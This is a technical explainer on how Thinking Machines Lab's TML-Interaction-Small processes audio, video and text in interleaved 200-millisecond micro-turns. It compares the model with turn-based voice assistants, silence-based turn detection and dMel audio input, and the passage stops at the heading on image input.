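# How TML-Interaction-Small processes audio, video and text in 200-millisecond micro-turns

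## How did voice assistants work before micro-turns?

TML-Interaction-Small is an AI model for live conversation that Thinking Machines Lab previewed in May 2026. It takes in sound, video and text, and it can speak while the other person is still speaking. According to the company's announcement, *Interaction Models*, it works in micro-turns, repeatedly processing 200 milliseconds of input and generating 200 milliseconds of output until the session ends. Most earlier voice assistants worked in whole turns, waiting for a person to finish before producing a complete answer. That arrangement came from text chatbots, and it causes trouble in speech.

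### How a transformer generates its output

The language models behind voice assistants are mostly transformers, a type of neural network that works on a sequence of tokens. A text token is usually a word or part of a word, and a speech token may be a code for a short slice of sound. The transformer computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the network again. A long answer takes hundreds of runs.

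On each run, the transformer takes account of everything earlier in the sequence through a mechanism called attention. In every attention layer, the network computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the newest token's query with each earlier token's key, and the closer the match, the more of that earlier token's value it mixes into the result. Later tokens don't affect earlier ones, so a token's key and value stay the same as the sequence grows. The software can therefore keep them in memory, in the KV cache, instead of recomputing them. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference* explains that without the cache, the model would have to reprocess the whole sequence for every new token, and the attention work for n tokens would grow with the cube of n instead of the square.

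The cache takes up a lot of memory. Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, give its size as 2 × L × H × D × b bytes per token, where L is the number of layers, H the number of key-value heads (parallel copies of the attention mechanism) in each layer, D the count of numbers per head and b the bytes per number. The 2 covers keys and values, which are stored separately. A model of about 70 billion parameters might have 80 layers, 8 heads per layer, 128 numbers per head and 2 bytes per number, which comes to 320 KiB per token, or 40 GiB for a single conversation of 128K tokens. The cache is also valid only while the earlier tokens stay the same. Uberti and Malkani (2026), two engineers at OpenAI, point out in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that shortening an old conversation to save space invalidates the cache, and the system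 then has to rebuild it.

A model runs in two phases. In prefill, it reads new input. All the input tokens are available at once, so the model can process them together while filling the cache. In decode, it writes its output one token per run, because each token depends on the one before. Prefill keeps a chip's arithmetic units busy, while each decode step has to read the model's parameters and the cache from memory to produce one token per conversation, so memory speed usually limits decoding speed. How To Scale Your Model gives the example of a 30-billion-parameter model running on 16 of Google's TPU v5e chips and serving four conversations of 8,192 tokens each, where one decode step takes at least 2.5 milliseconds.

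A turn-based voice assistant processes the user's whole utterance during prefill, then generates its reply during decode. The mathematics of attention doesn't require the input to be a finished utterance. That convention comes from text chat, where the user presses "send" and the system doesn't have to guess when the message is complete.

### From three models to one

The oldest design is a cascade, a chain of separate models that run one after another. In the original ChatGPT voice mode, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), a speech-to-text model transcribed the user, a large language model wrote a reply, and a text-to-speech model read it aloud. Dialogue systems from before large language models often had more stages. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the standard ones as speech recognition, language understanding, dialogue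 management, text generation and speech synthesis, in that order.

A cascade's one real advantage is that its middle stage can be any good text model. But each stage adds delay, and the transcript leaves out most of the information in a voice. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) put the average delay of the three-model cascade at 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 as the language model and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. The language model could not detect the speaker's tone or background noise, tell several speakers apart, or laugh or sing in reply.

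GPT-4o, which OpenAI announced in May 2024, replaced the chain with one network that handles sound directly. OpenAI reported that it responded in 320 milliseconds on average and 232 at best, close to the pace of human conversation. ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode used this kind of single speech model. This design removed the transcription loss and most of the delay, but it left a problem of timing that users could miss.

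The single model still received one complete turn and returned another. According to Uberti and Malkani, a separate turn detector still determined when a turn had ended, and the large model could start work only after that.

### Deciding that a turn is over

Turn detectors usually rely on voice-activity detection (VAD), a small component that estimates from the audio whether someone is speaking. When speech has stopped for longer than a set limit, the software ends the turn and passes the recording to the model.

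OpenAI's *Voice activity detection (VAD)*, a guide for developers who use its speech models, describes a default mode with few settings. These include an activation threshold between 0 and 1, where a higher value requires louder sound, a padding value for how much audio to keep from just before speech began, and a silence duration after which the turn ends. The guide's example sets that duration to 500 milliseconds. For ChatGPT's own voice mode, outside researchers had to infer how it detected turns. *Everything Counts*, a 2025 paper on how people talk with voice agents, concluded that all the evidence pointed to pauses in speech. OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 that Advanced Voice Mode detected turns by silence, and said that a brief pause or some background noise could be mistaken for the end of a turn.

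Silence is a poor signal that someone has finished speaking, because people also pause mid-sentence. *The Importance of Speech Genre for End-of-Turn Detector Training*, a 2026 paper that compares several detectors, notes that two widely used ones, WebRTC VAD and Silero VAD, can't tell a pause for thought from a finished turn because they rely only on the length of the silence. Developers setting the timer therefore have to choose between a system that interrupts and one that responds slowly.

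Human speakers avoid this choice by predicting when a turn will end. *Triadic Multi-party Voice Activity Projection for Turn-taking in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2025) cites gaps of 100 to 300 milliseconds between speakers, but a person takes 600 to 1,500 milliseconds to prepare an utterance, so people must start planning a reply before the other person stops. A silence timer can only react after speech stops. The same paper gives 500 to 1,000 milliseconds of silence as the usual threshold in dialogue systems, which may still be too short to prevent many interruptions. In recordings of Turkish speech, *When Should a Voice Agent Speak?* (2026) found that the median pause within a turn was half a second. A fixed timer had to wait 1.38 seconds at the end of every turn to interrupt no more than 10% of those pauses.

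OpenAI's guide also describes a better detector, a "semantic" mode in which a classifier estimates from the user's words how likely it is that the user has finished. The system replies at once if the probability is high and waits for a timeout if it is low. SmartTurn, an open detector with 8 million parameters, analyzes the speech up to a pause and labels it complete or incomplete. It is less clear how much such methods help. In the Turkish study's simulation, a text model fine-tuned for this task cut the average delay by just under 0.1 seconds at the same 10% interruption rate. That is a small gain on a wait of well over a second, though the simulation covered only one language and other detectors may do better.

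### One pause, step by step

Suppose a user says "Book the table for", stops for 1.5 seconds to count the guests, and then adds "six people", which takes 0.7 seconds to say. The system has a silence limit of 500 milliseconds, as in OpenAI's example, and a single speech model that needs 0.3 seconds to produce its first sound.

| Time after "for" | The user | The surrounding software | New audio that reaches the model |
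|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | stops to think | starts timing the silence | none |
| 0.5 s | is still thinking | ends the turn and calls the model | "Book the table for" |
| 0.8 s | is still thinking | plays the first sound of the reply | none |
| 1.5 s | begins "six people" | registers speech and cancels the reply | none |
| 2.2 s | has finished | starts timing the silence again | none |
| 2.7 s | waits | ends the second turn and calls the model | "six people" |

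At 0.5 seconds the model receives a fragment and has to respond to it. It might ask "For how many people?", which would be a sensible reply if the user had finished. The question is already playing when the user resumes, so they talk over each other. A longer timer would not have helped much. Even the 1.38 seconds from the Turkish study would have run out just before the user spoke again, and a limit above 1.5 seconds would add that much silence before every reply.

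A semantic detector would have a good chance of recognizing that the user hasn't finished here, since a sentence that ends in "for" is incomplete. It would have a harder time if the user said "Cancel my order", paused, and then added "unless it has already shipped". "Cancel my order" is a complete sentence, so a model that can use tools might cancel the order during the pause.

The last column of the table shows a separate problem that better turn detection does not solve. Between 0.5 and 2.7 seconds, the model receives nothing from the user. For part of that time it is in the decode phase, and the only tokens added to its sequence are the ones it has just generated. Thinking Machines Lab describes this as perception that "freezes" until the model finishes or is interrupted. The lab is describing its competitors' products, but OpenAI's own documentation fits the description. *Realtime conversations*,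 OpenAI's guide to live sessions with its speech models, explains that when the server detects speech during a response, it cancels that response and starts a new one. The server also removes the part of the old reply that the user never heard, so that the record of the conversation matches what was played.

When the detector registers speech from the user, the system cancels the model's output, whatever the words are. The model plays no part in stopping because it has not yet received those words, so "mm-hmm" and "no, wait" can have the same effect. A model in this position also cannot correct a mispronunciation while the user is reading aloud, or translate a speech as it is being given, because both tasks require it to receive new input while it is producing output.

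### Half-duplex and full-duplex

In telecommunications, a half-duplex channel carries signals in both directions but only one way at a time, like a walkie-talkie. A full-duplex channel carries signals both ways at once, like a telephone line. A turn-based AI model is half-duplex, while a full-duplex model can take in and produce signals at the same time.

The terms are easy to misapply because a product can keep its microphone open while it plays a reply, as the system in the table does, even though the model inside it is half-duplex. Lu and colleagues count more than a dozen recent systems presented as full-duplex and find that the label covers quite different designs. In some, a separate controller cuts off the reply when it detects an interruption, while in others the model handles the user's audio and its own in parallel. The goal of full-duplex conversation is also older than today's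 models. Google Duplex, which phoned a hair salon and a restaurant to make bookings in a 2018 demonstration, used a cascade with carefully tuned timing.

Some developers instead make the half-duplex design explicit with push-to-talk. The user holds down a key while speaking and releases it to get an answer, much like pressing "send" in a text chat. Because the user marks the end of the turn, the system doesn't have to infer it from silence and risk misreading a pause. The model still takes in nothing while it talks, but OpenAI tells developers that push-to-talk "works surprisingly well" for some applications.

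On 11 May 2026, Thinking Machines Lab announced a research preview of what it calls interaction models, which manage the timing of a live exchange themselves, and published test results for the first, TML-Interaction-Small. The lab trained the model from scratch to take in audio, video and text continuously and to respond in speech and text, with a slower background model for longer reasoning and tool use. The lab names Moshi, PersonaPlex and Nemotron VoiceChat as full-duplex speech systems that already work without a turn detector, but describes them as smaller models that aim at low delay more than at intelligence. It calls TML-Interaction-Small the first model that is strong both in interaction and in intelligence and instruction-following. It also says that no existing model can meaningfully perform its tests of speaking up in response to something on video, such as counting push-ups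 aloud as a person does them. The lab did not open the model to the public with the announcement, but promised a limited preview "in the coming months" and a wider release later in the year.

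## What happens in one 200-millisecond micro-turn?

TML-Interaction-Small completes five micro-turns every second, whether or not anyone is speaking. In each one, it reads the user's latest input before it generates its own output.

### Two streams in one sequence

A live conversation has two streams, one from the user to the model and one back, and both run all the time. A transformer, however, works on a single sequence. Thinking Machines Lab merges the streams by cutting both into 200-millisecond chunks and alternating them. In the notation of *Native Interaction Models*, a set of reading notes on the lab's announcement, the model works on this sequence:

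input 0, output 0, input 1, output 1, input 2, output 2, …

Each chunk is a group of tokens. An input chunk can hold any combination of sound, video and text, and an output chunk can hold speech and text. Each minute of conversation adds 300 pairs of input and output chunks to the sequence.

The model reads each input chunk in a small prefill and generates each output chunk in a short decode, so the two phases alternate five times a second instead of once per turn. Each chunk adds its keys and values to the end of the KV cache, and the existing entries stay valid because nothing earlier in the sequence changes.

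The model still alternates between reading and writing, but while it generates output 3, the microphone records input 4 and the loudspeaker plays speech from an earlier chunk. In the restaurant-booking example, the turn-based model received nothing from the user for more than two seconds. A micro-turn model that keeps pace is only about a fifth of a second behind the user, plus the time the sound takes to cross the network.

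The alternation also limits how far the model's speech can get ahead of what the user has heard. A turn-based model can generate speech faster than a loudspeaker plays it, so when the user interrupts, the server may hold several seconds of unheard speech. This is why OpenAI's server trims the record after an interruption. A micro-turn model generates speech only as fast as the user hears it, so an interruption should leave a few hundred milliseconds unheard at most.

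### What each chunk depends on

The difference from a turn-based model is easiest to see in the probabilities. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Proactive Spoken Turns via a Generalized Style-Aware Full-Duplex Framework*, describe a turn-based model as one that waits for the complete utterance, x, and then generates its reply y piece by piece:

P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

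The vertical bar means "given". Every factor contains the same x, so nothing the user does after the reply begins affects the rest of it.

In the micro-turn sequence, the user's side arrives in chunks x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, and the model's side consists of chunks y₀, y₁, y₂:

P(y₀ | x₀) × P(y₁ | x₀, y₀, x₁) × P(y₂ | x₀, y₀, x₁, y₁, x₂) × …

The model predicts output chunk t from all input through chunk t and all its own earlier output. Thinking Machines Lab has not published a formula, but this one follows from the order of the sequence. *From Turn-Taking to Synchronous Dialogue* (Chen and Yu, 2025), a survey of full-duplex speech models, presents this formula as a general training objective for these models. The user's next chunk can depend on what the model has just said, so the model has to process the chunks in order as they arrive.

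In the micro-turn sequence, input t comes just before output t, so output t can respond to input t. Pan and colleagues' own full-duplex formula uses only the input from before step t. Taken literally, that would delay every reaction by one more step, or 200 milliseconds here.

Pan and colleagues also split each step into a choice of whether to speak, z, and a choice of what to say:

P(zₜ, yₜ | history) = P(zₜ | history) × P(yₜ | zₜ, history)

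A fully integrated model has no separate component that computes z, so the choice is implicit in whether it outputs speech or silence. Pan and colleagues expect that when one network has to learn both fast timing and careful content, improving one will worsen the other. They propose using a small separate controller to decide when to speak and a larger model to generate the words. Thinking Machines Lab instead trains one network to do both and expects the timing to improve as the network grows.

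### Silence, overlap and elapsed time

The micro-turn sequence preserves the pauses in a conversation, whereas a turn-based model's record places one speech directly after another and leaves them out. If the user says nothing for a second, five input chunks of near-silence enter the context, and the model can attend to them as it can to words.

During the 1.5-second pause after "Book the table for", a micro-turn model would receive about seven silent chunks, with the unfinished sentence still in its context. Because the sentence is incomplete, the model could stay silent after each chunk, and it would not need a waiting time set in advance. If the pause lasted ten seconds, the model could offer help.

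Overlapping speech enters the context in a similar way. When the user and the model talk at once, an input chunk with the user's speech sits next to an output chunk with the model's. *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026), a paper on converting an ordinary language model to full-duplex speech, describes interruptions and murmurs such as "mm-hm" as ordinary events in the signal when the timeline is continuous. It contrasts this with systems that treat them as special cases for an external turn detector.

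The sequence also conveys elapsed time, because each pair of chunks represents a fifth of a second. One of the lab's test prompts asks for a reminder to breathe in and out every 4 seconds, which is every 20 pairs. Another of its examples is "How long did it take me to run one mile?" An eight-minute mile spans 2,400 pairs. The lab says the model has "a direct sense of elapsed time" but does not explain how the model measures it. The model must still learn to use the timing information in the sequence, which is presumably harder over 2,400 pairs than over 20. A turn-based system could get some of the same information if its developers added timestamps, but a timestamp would not prompt it to speak when the 4 seconds were up.

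A turn-based assistant is silent when its model isn't running. TML-Interaction-Small runs continuously, so it has to predict silence as well as speech, in chunks of 200 milliseconds. The lab has not said how it represents a chunk without speech, which could be silent audio, a special token or nothing at all.

Silence is probably the most common output. Levinson and Torreira (2015), in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, analyzed 348 English telephone conversations, about 38 hours of audio. Only one person was speaking for 77% of the time, both were speaking for 3.8%, and neither was for 19.2%. If the two people talked equally, each was silent for nearly 58% of the call. A model that took an equal part in such a conversation would therefore generate silence in more than half of its chunks, and so would a model counting push-ups aloud. The model keeps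 running during these silences, so they still use the operator's computing resources.

### An interruption, chunk by chunk

Suppose the model is confirming a booking. It has said "Your table is booked for Friday" and is continuing with "at seven" when the user says "No, Thursday". The user starts speaking 0.3 seconds into the period shown below and finishes at 1.0 seconds. The last column assumes that each output starts playing 100 milliseconds after its input chunk ends. That delay and the model's choices are invented, but the order of events follows from the design.

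| Chunk | Recorded | Input from the user | Output from the model | User hears the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0–0.2 s | silence | "at" | 0.3–0.5 s |
| 1 | 0.2–0.4 s | silence, then "n–" | "sev–" | 0.5–0.7 s |
| 2 | 0.4–0.6 s | "–o" | silence | 0.7–0.9 s |
| 3 | 0.6–0.8 s | "Thurs–" | silence | 0.9–1.1 s |
| 4 | 0.8–1.0 s | "–day" | silence | 1.1–1.3 s |
| 5 | 1.0–1.2 s | silence | "Thurs–" | 1.3–1.5 s |
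| 6 | 1.2–1.4 s | silence | "–day" | 1.5–1.7 s |
| 7 | 1.4–1.6 s | silence | "then" | 1.7–1.9 s |

The interruption begins in chunk 1 with a tenth of a second of an "n" sound. This could be the start of "no", "nice" or a hum of agreement, so the model continues with "sev–". By the end of chunk 2 it has received the whole word "no", and it stops in the middle of "seven" without any outside component cancelling its speech. The model keeps generating output at the same pace, but the output is now silence.

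If the user had said "mm-hm" at the same moment, the first two rows would have looked almost the same, but after chunk 2 the model could have finished "seven" and carried on. The difference between a backchannel like this and an interruption often matters. Of the 200 cases of overlapping speech that Levinson and Torreira examined from the telephone calls, 73% involved a backchannel or a short word of agreement such as "yeah" or "right", so most overlap in that sample had little to do with anyone trying to take over the conversation.

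At the end of the user's sentence, the model produces silence for chunk 4 and begins its reply in chunk 5. It could have begun one chunk earlier. By the end of chunk 4 it had received all of "Thursday", and if it had predicted that nothing more would follow, the user would have heard the reply at 1.1 seconds, a tenth of a second after finishing. But it would have risked interrupting a user who was going on to say "Thursday the twelfth".

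The table also shows that the pairs in the sequence differ slightly from what happens in the room. The model generates "sev–" right after it receives the "n" sound, but the user hears "sev–" while finishing "no" and starting on "Thursday". If this offset stays constant, the model can learn it in training. An unsteady connection would make the offset vary, and the lab warns that the experience "degrades significantly" without a good connection. It hopes to train the model to cope better with late chunks.

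### How long a reaction takes

The time between an event on the user's side and the first change in what the user hears has several parts. First the event waits for its chunk to close. If it happens just before the end of a chunk, the wait is almost nothing, and if it happens just after the start, the wait is almost 200 milliseconds. Events can fall anywhere within a chunk, so the average wait is 100 milliseconds. The chunk then travels to the server, the model reads it and generates an output, the output travels back, and the user's device starts to play it. As a sum:

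delay = wait for the chunk to close + network to the server + computation + network back + playback buffer

Thinking Machines Lab hasn't published its playback schedule or its computing time per chunk, so any total depends on assumptions. The table includes 100 milliseconds for everything after the chunk closes. That could be 25 milliseconds for the network each way and 50 for computation, with playback starting immediately. The fastest possible reaction then takes 100 to 300 milliseconds, with an average of 200.

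The user's device might instead hold each output until the next 200-millisecond mark, which would keep the speech smooth when some chunks took longer than others. Playback would then always start 200 milliseconds after the chunk closed, and the reaction time would range from 200 to 400 milliseconds. A larger buffer would protect against a worse connection but add its own length to every reaction.

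These times assume the model reacts to the first chunk containing any trace of the event. Each further chunk it listens to before reacting adds 200 milliseconds. In the table, the user begins to speak at 0.3 seconds, and the model's voice could have stopped at 0.5 seconds at the earliest. It stopped at 0.7 seconds because the model used one more chunk to identify the word. The lab reports a delay between turns of 0.40 seconds on one test. An average reaction of 200 milliseconds plus one extra chunk would give the same number, but so would other combinations.

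Apart from the delay, the server also has to keep up with the input. A new chunk arrives every 200 milliseconds, so the server has to finish each pair in less than 200 milliseconds on average. If each pair took 210 milliseconds, the model would fall 10 milliseconds further behind with every chunk, and after one minute it would be reacting to events from 3 seconds earlier. Chen and Yu also state a 200-millisecond limit on computing each output, but they take it from research on human conversation, and it matches this one only because the chunks happen to be 200 milliseconds long.

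The Decoder's *Thinking Machines Lab ships its first model* points out that a model responding every 200 milliseconds can't also spend minutes reasoning or searching the web, and the lab gives that work to the background model.

### Why 200 milliseconds?

The only reason the lab gives for using 200-millisecond chunks is that they enable "near real-time concurrency of multiple input and output modalities", which would be just as true of 150 or 250 milliseconds. The announcement doesn't compare chunk lengths or connect the number to human conversation. But 200 milliseconds is a famous figure in the study of conversation, so readers may suspect that the lab chose it to match human timing.

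The best-known source for the figure is *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (Stivers et al., 2009), which timed answers to yes-or-no questions in video recordings of natural conversation in ten languages. It found that speakers of all ten avoided talking at the same time and kept the silence between turns short. The average gap in each language fell within 250 milliseconds of the average across all ten. According to *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*, which reviews the study, the overall mean was 208 milliseconds, with Japanese the fastest at 7 and Danish the slowest at 469.

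The 200-millisecond figure is better supported as the most common gap than as the average, which varies between studies. Levinson and Torreira collected figures from four studies and warn that the methods differ. English speakers averaged 236 milliseconds in the ten-language study but between 410 and 480 in three other measurements. For Dutch, one study found an average gap of 108 milliseconds and another found an average overlap of 78. The averages may differ partly because the ten-language study counted nods and audible intakes of breath as the start of an answer, which shortens the gaps. A more recent analysis of 24 languages, cited in *Human turn-taking development*, found an average of 59 milliseconds.

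The most common gap needs careful interpretation. *Ultrasound measurements of interactive turn-taking in question-answer sequences* notes that many quick transitions in recorded conversation come before backchannels or turns that open with a filler, which take less planning than a full answer. An assistant could also respond quickly by starting with "well".

People achieve such gaps by planning a reply while the other person is still talking. *Timing in Conversation* reasons that, since even a short answer takes about a second to plan, a turn has to last at least about 800 milliseconds before anyone can reply to it with a 200-millisecond gap. *Gesture, spatial cognition and the evolution of language* reports that the fastest human response to an expected signal also takes about 200 milliseconds. The same gap is the most common one in sign languages.

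This research measures the gaps between turns, not how finely a listener divides up incoming sound. A 200-millisecond chunk doesn't produce a 200-millisecond gap. In the worked example, the gap was 100 milliseconds if the model anticipated the end of the sentence and 300 if it waited for one silent chunk. The lesson from human conversation is that a model has to begin its reply before it has clear evidence of silence, and the micro-turn design allows this with any reasonably short chunk.

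The research is more useful for setting an upper limit on the delay. Levinson and Torreira report that people do not perceive a gap or an overlap of less than 120 milliseconds, so reacting faster than that gains little. But when the answer to an invitation or a request comes after more than 300 milliseconds, it is less likely to be a plain yes, and in experiments listeners expected an unwelcome answer after a gap of 600 milliseconds or longer. A voice assistant that takes 600 milliseconds to agree may therefore sound reluctant.

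The table below estimates the effects of other chunk lengths. It again allows 100 milliseconds for everything after the chunk closes. It also assumes that each pair has 20 milliseconds of fixed overhead for work, such as handling the request, that takes the same time at any chunk length. Both numbers are invented for illustration, and in a real system the computing time would vary somewhat with chunk length.

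| Chunk length | Pairs per second | Fastest reaction, average | Fastest reaction, worst case | Share of time lost to overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 ms | 25 | 120 ms | 140 ms | 50% |
| 100 ms | 10 | 150 ms | 200 ms | 20% |
| 200 ms | 5 | 200 ms | 300 ms | 10% |
| 500 ms | 2 | 350 ms | 600 ms | 4% |
| 1,000 ms | 1 | 600 ms | 1,100 ms | 2% |

Halving the chunk from 200 milliseconds to 100 cuts the average reaction time by 50 milliseconds but doubles the overhead. The overhead matters because the lab found that existing serving software wasted a significant amount of time on each small prefill, and it had to build its own method. Half-second chunks would save little computation, and the worst-case reaction time would reach 600 milliseconds, the delay at which people start to hear reluctance. The model would also have to generate half a second of speech before it could use any new input.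 On these assumptions, a chunk between 100 and 250 milliseconds looks sensible.

Practice elsewhere is loosely consistent with that. Chen and Yu describe a "cognitive clock" of 100 to 200 milliseconds in full-duplex systems, so the lab's choice is at the slow end. Shorter chunks may also be harder for the model to handle. Pan and colleagues tested the timing of general speech models with 640-millisecond chunks, a length they chose to balance fine timing against the models' robustness. Unlike TML-Interaction-Small, those models had not been trained from scratch on short chunks.

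Another finding gives only weak support for 200-millisecond chunks. Levinson and Torreira note that listeners can recognize silence as silence only after about 200 milliseconds, because consonants such as "p" and "t" contain silent stretches of up to 180 milliseconds. A single silent 80-millisecond chunk could therefore be the middle of a word. But the model also has all the earlier chunks in its context, so it can get the same information from two or three short silent chunks as from one long one.

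### Does the model only appear to be full-duplex?

In a June 2026 survey of full-duplex systems, Lu and colleagues object to designs of this kind. They distinguish "substantive" full-duplex systems, in which the user's speech can influence what the system is doing at that moment, from "apparent" ones, which only give that impression. Their main example of an apparent system is SyncLLM, a 2024 research model that also alternates fixed chunks of the user's speech and its own. They argue that SyncLLM can change course only at the boundary between chunks, so it cannot respond to the user's speech during a chunk. They add that chunk-aligned systems keep generating across the boundary when a user interrupts, whereas a system should stop within about 200 milliseconds.

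The survey does not assess TML-Interaction-Small, but the model's sequence has the same alternating form, so the objection deserves an answer. The answer is different for each of the objection's two claims.

The claim about what happens within a chunk is correct. Once the model has begun output 1, nothing the user says can change it, because the new sound belongs to input 2. But every digital system has some smallest unit of time. Moshi, which handles both streams in parallel, works in frames of 80 milliseconds. Lu and colleagues give that as its minimum reaction time but still describe its timing as continuous. The difference between 80 and 200 milliseconds is one of degree, and it is hard to see why it should separate real full-duplex systems from apparent ones. Chen and Yu's survey includes SyncLLM as a full-duplex model, although it also reserves "true full-duplex" for systems that listen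 and speak simultaneously.

Output 2 depends on input 2, so the model can stop at the first boundary after an interruption. Whether it stops there depends on its training, so the claim about crossing the boundary does not follow from the design. A badly trained model with the same sequence could keep talking for ten chunks after the interruption, and so could one with much shorter frames.

The 200-millisecond target is a more serious difficulty. If computation and transmission take 100 milliseconds, the model meets the target only when the interruption begins in the last 100 milliseconds of a chunk, which happens half the time. The chunk then contains less than 100 milliseconds of the user's speech, so to stop in time the model would have to react to a fragment of sound that might turn out to be "mm-hm". If it listens to one more chunk, as in the worked example, it takes 300 to 500 milliseconds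 to stop. At this chunk length, a micro-turn model will therefore rarely be able to tell an interruption from a murmur of agreement and still stop within the target.

It isn't clear that people manage it either. Levinson and Torreira cite 350 milliseconds for choosing between two prepared spoken responses. Continuing or stopping is also a choice between two options, although stopping may be quicker than starting to speak. In their telephone data, when one speaker took over from another with an overlap, the overlap averaged 275 milliseconds. A model that stopped after 400 milliseconds would be a little slow by that standard, but users might not find it strange.

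Lu and colleagues also write that chunk-alternating designs cannot represent sustained simultaneous speech, as in live translation. This seems wrong for the interleaved sequence, since every input chunk and every output chunk can contain speech for minutes on end, and they credit SyncLLM with this ability in their comparison table. More plausibly, they report that no system in their survey could sustain simultaneous speech reliably, which they attribute largely to a lack of training recordings.

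An experiment could settle whether the user's speech influences the model while the model is speaking, but according to Lu and colleagues, no public benchmark includes it. A tester would play the model the same conversation several times, identical up to a moment when the model is speaking. The user would then say "no" in one version, say "mm-hm" in another and stay silent in a third. If the outputs began to differ within a chunk or two, the user's speech would be influencing the model while it spoke. If they stayed the same until the model reached the end of its sentence, the model would be following a schedule. One of the lab's own tests, CueSpeak, comes close, but it tests whether the model can start speaking while the user is still talking. For example, the model may have to supply the right word whenever the user slips into another language. A model that ignored the user's speech until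 the end of the turn could not get full marks.

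## How do sound, images and text enter and leave the model?

A transformer works on vectors, which are fixed-length lists of numbers, with one vector for each token. It can't use sound samples or pixels directly, so in every micro-turn the system has to convert 200 milliseconds of sound, and any video or text that came with it, into vectors. It then has to convert the transformer's output vectors back into speech and text.

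TML-Interaction-Small feeds lightly processed sound and images straight into its main transformer, a design Thinking Machines Lab calls encoder-free early fusion. Many other models that handle several kinds of input first analyze sound or images with encoders, which are large separate networks, and then pass the results to the language model. The lab's diagram of a single micro-turn shows three inputs. Text passes through an embedding layer, a video frame passes through a small network called an hMLP, and audio arrives in a format called dMel. All three are combined in a "bag of embeddings", which feeds the transformer. The only outputs are text and speech, so the model can take in video but can't produce it.

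The lab's post covers all this in one paragraph and leaves out nearly every setting. The best source for the missing details is Inkling, a family of models that the lab released with open weights in July 2026. The vLLM team, which develops an open-source program for running language models, says Inkling has the same lightweight image and audio inputs as the interaction-model preview. Inkling-Small also has the same total and active parameter counts as TML-Interaction-Small. But the lab hasn't confirmed that the settings match, so any number taken from Inkling is only an inference about TML-Interaction-Small. Inkling outputs only text, so its code doesn't show how TML-Interaction-Small produces speech.

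### Sound in

A microphone signal is a list of air-pressure measurements. Inkling takes 16,000 of them per second, or 3,200 per 200-millisecond chunk. The individual measurements are not very informative. Recognizing a vowel or a tone of voice requires knowing which frequencies are strong at each moment, which a mel spectrogram records.

To make one, software takes a short window of sound, calculates its energy at each frequency, and adds up the energy within each of a set of bands. The bands follow the mel scale, which approximates human hearing, so they are narrow at low pitches and wide at high ones. The software then takes the logarithm of each band's energy, because people hear loudness roughly in ratios. The result is a single column of numbers called a frame. The software then moves the window forward a little to make the next frame. According to Hugging Face's *Inkling* (2026), the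 documentation for the released code, Inkling uses 80 bands and a 100-millisecond window and makes a new frame every 50 milliseconds.

These 80 numbers can take any value. Bai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2024), in *dMel*, proposed rounding each one to the nearest of a few fixed levels. They worked at Apple and wanted speech in a form that a language model could handle like text, without having to train an encoder first. Their levels are evenly spaced:

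δ = (M − m) / 2ᴷ

levels: m, m + δ, m + 2δ, …, m + (2ᴷ − 1)δ

Here m and M are the smallest and largest values in the whole dataset, and K is the number of bits stored per band. Bai and colleagues set K to 4, which gives 16 levels. The software stores only the number of the nearest level.

Inkling also has 16 levels, but with fixed limits of −7 and 2 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, and it clips any value outside them. The copy of the released settings hosted by the software company Red Hat AI gives the same figures. With the formula from the *dMel* paper, those limits make each step 9/16, or 0.5625. Four bands of an invented frame would then come out like this:

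| Measured value | Steps above −7 | Level stored | Value of that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 13.16 | 13 | 0.31 |
| −1.00 | 10.67 | 11 | −0.81 |
| −3.20 | 6.76 | 7 | −3.06 |
| −8.20, clipped to −7 | 0 | 0 | −7.00 |

The system would keep 13, 11, 7 and 0 for these bands, and 76 more small numbers for the rest of the frame. Each step up means nearly four times as much energy, which seems very coarse for speech.

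Rounding the values in a mel spectrogram had little effect on speech in tests. Bai and colleagues converted recorded speech to a mel spectrogram, rounded it, turned it back into sound and ran a speech recognizer on the result. The recognizer got 2.11% of the words wrong, compared with 2.08% without the rounding and 2.02% on the original recordings. Human listeners rated the naturalness of the rounded version at 3.68 out of 5 and the unrounded one at 3.80, a difference within the margin of error. Rounding to only 8 levels lost too much information, while using 32 slightly improved recognition on difficult recordings but made speech generation worse.

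The number of frames per second had a larger effect. When Bai and colleagues halved it from 80 to 40, the error rate on unrounded spectrograms rose from 2.13% to 2.36%. Inkling uses 20 frames per second. This low rate may do less harm than the trend suggests, because Inkling has to understand the sound but doesn't have to reconstruct it. They also found that their model could handle up to four frames in one step with similar error rates. But each step kept all 80 numbers from every frame, whereas Inkling has 80 numbers for each 50 milliseconds.

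The model then turns the 80 levels into one vector for the transformer. In the *dMel* paper, the model looks up a short vector for each band's level, joins the 80 short vectors end to end, and multiplies the result by a matrix of learned weights. Inkling uses a simpler method. A printout of its structure from the hosting company FriendliAI includes an audio table with 1,280 rows, one for every combination of 80 bands and 16 levels. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026) explains that the model picks out the row for each band and adds the 80 rows together.

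The two methods are closely related, because multiplying the joined vector by a matrix gives the same answer as multiplying each short vector by its own slice of the matrix and adding the results. Those products could be computed in advance and stored in a table, which would have 1,280 rows. In the large Inkling model, where each vector has 6,144 numbers, the table holds about 7.9 million of the model's 975 billion parameters. The table and a step that rescales the result make up the model's entire audio front end.

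If the May model also makes a frame every 50 milliseconds, each 200-millisecond chunk contributes four audio tokens, or 1,200 per minute. The lab hasn't published the actual number. With a 100-millisecond window, each frame shares half its sound with the one before, so the four frames have to include some sound from the previous chunk or wait for some from the next. A live system would presumably use the previous chunk, since waiting would add delay.

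### Images in

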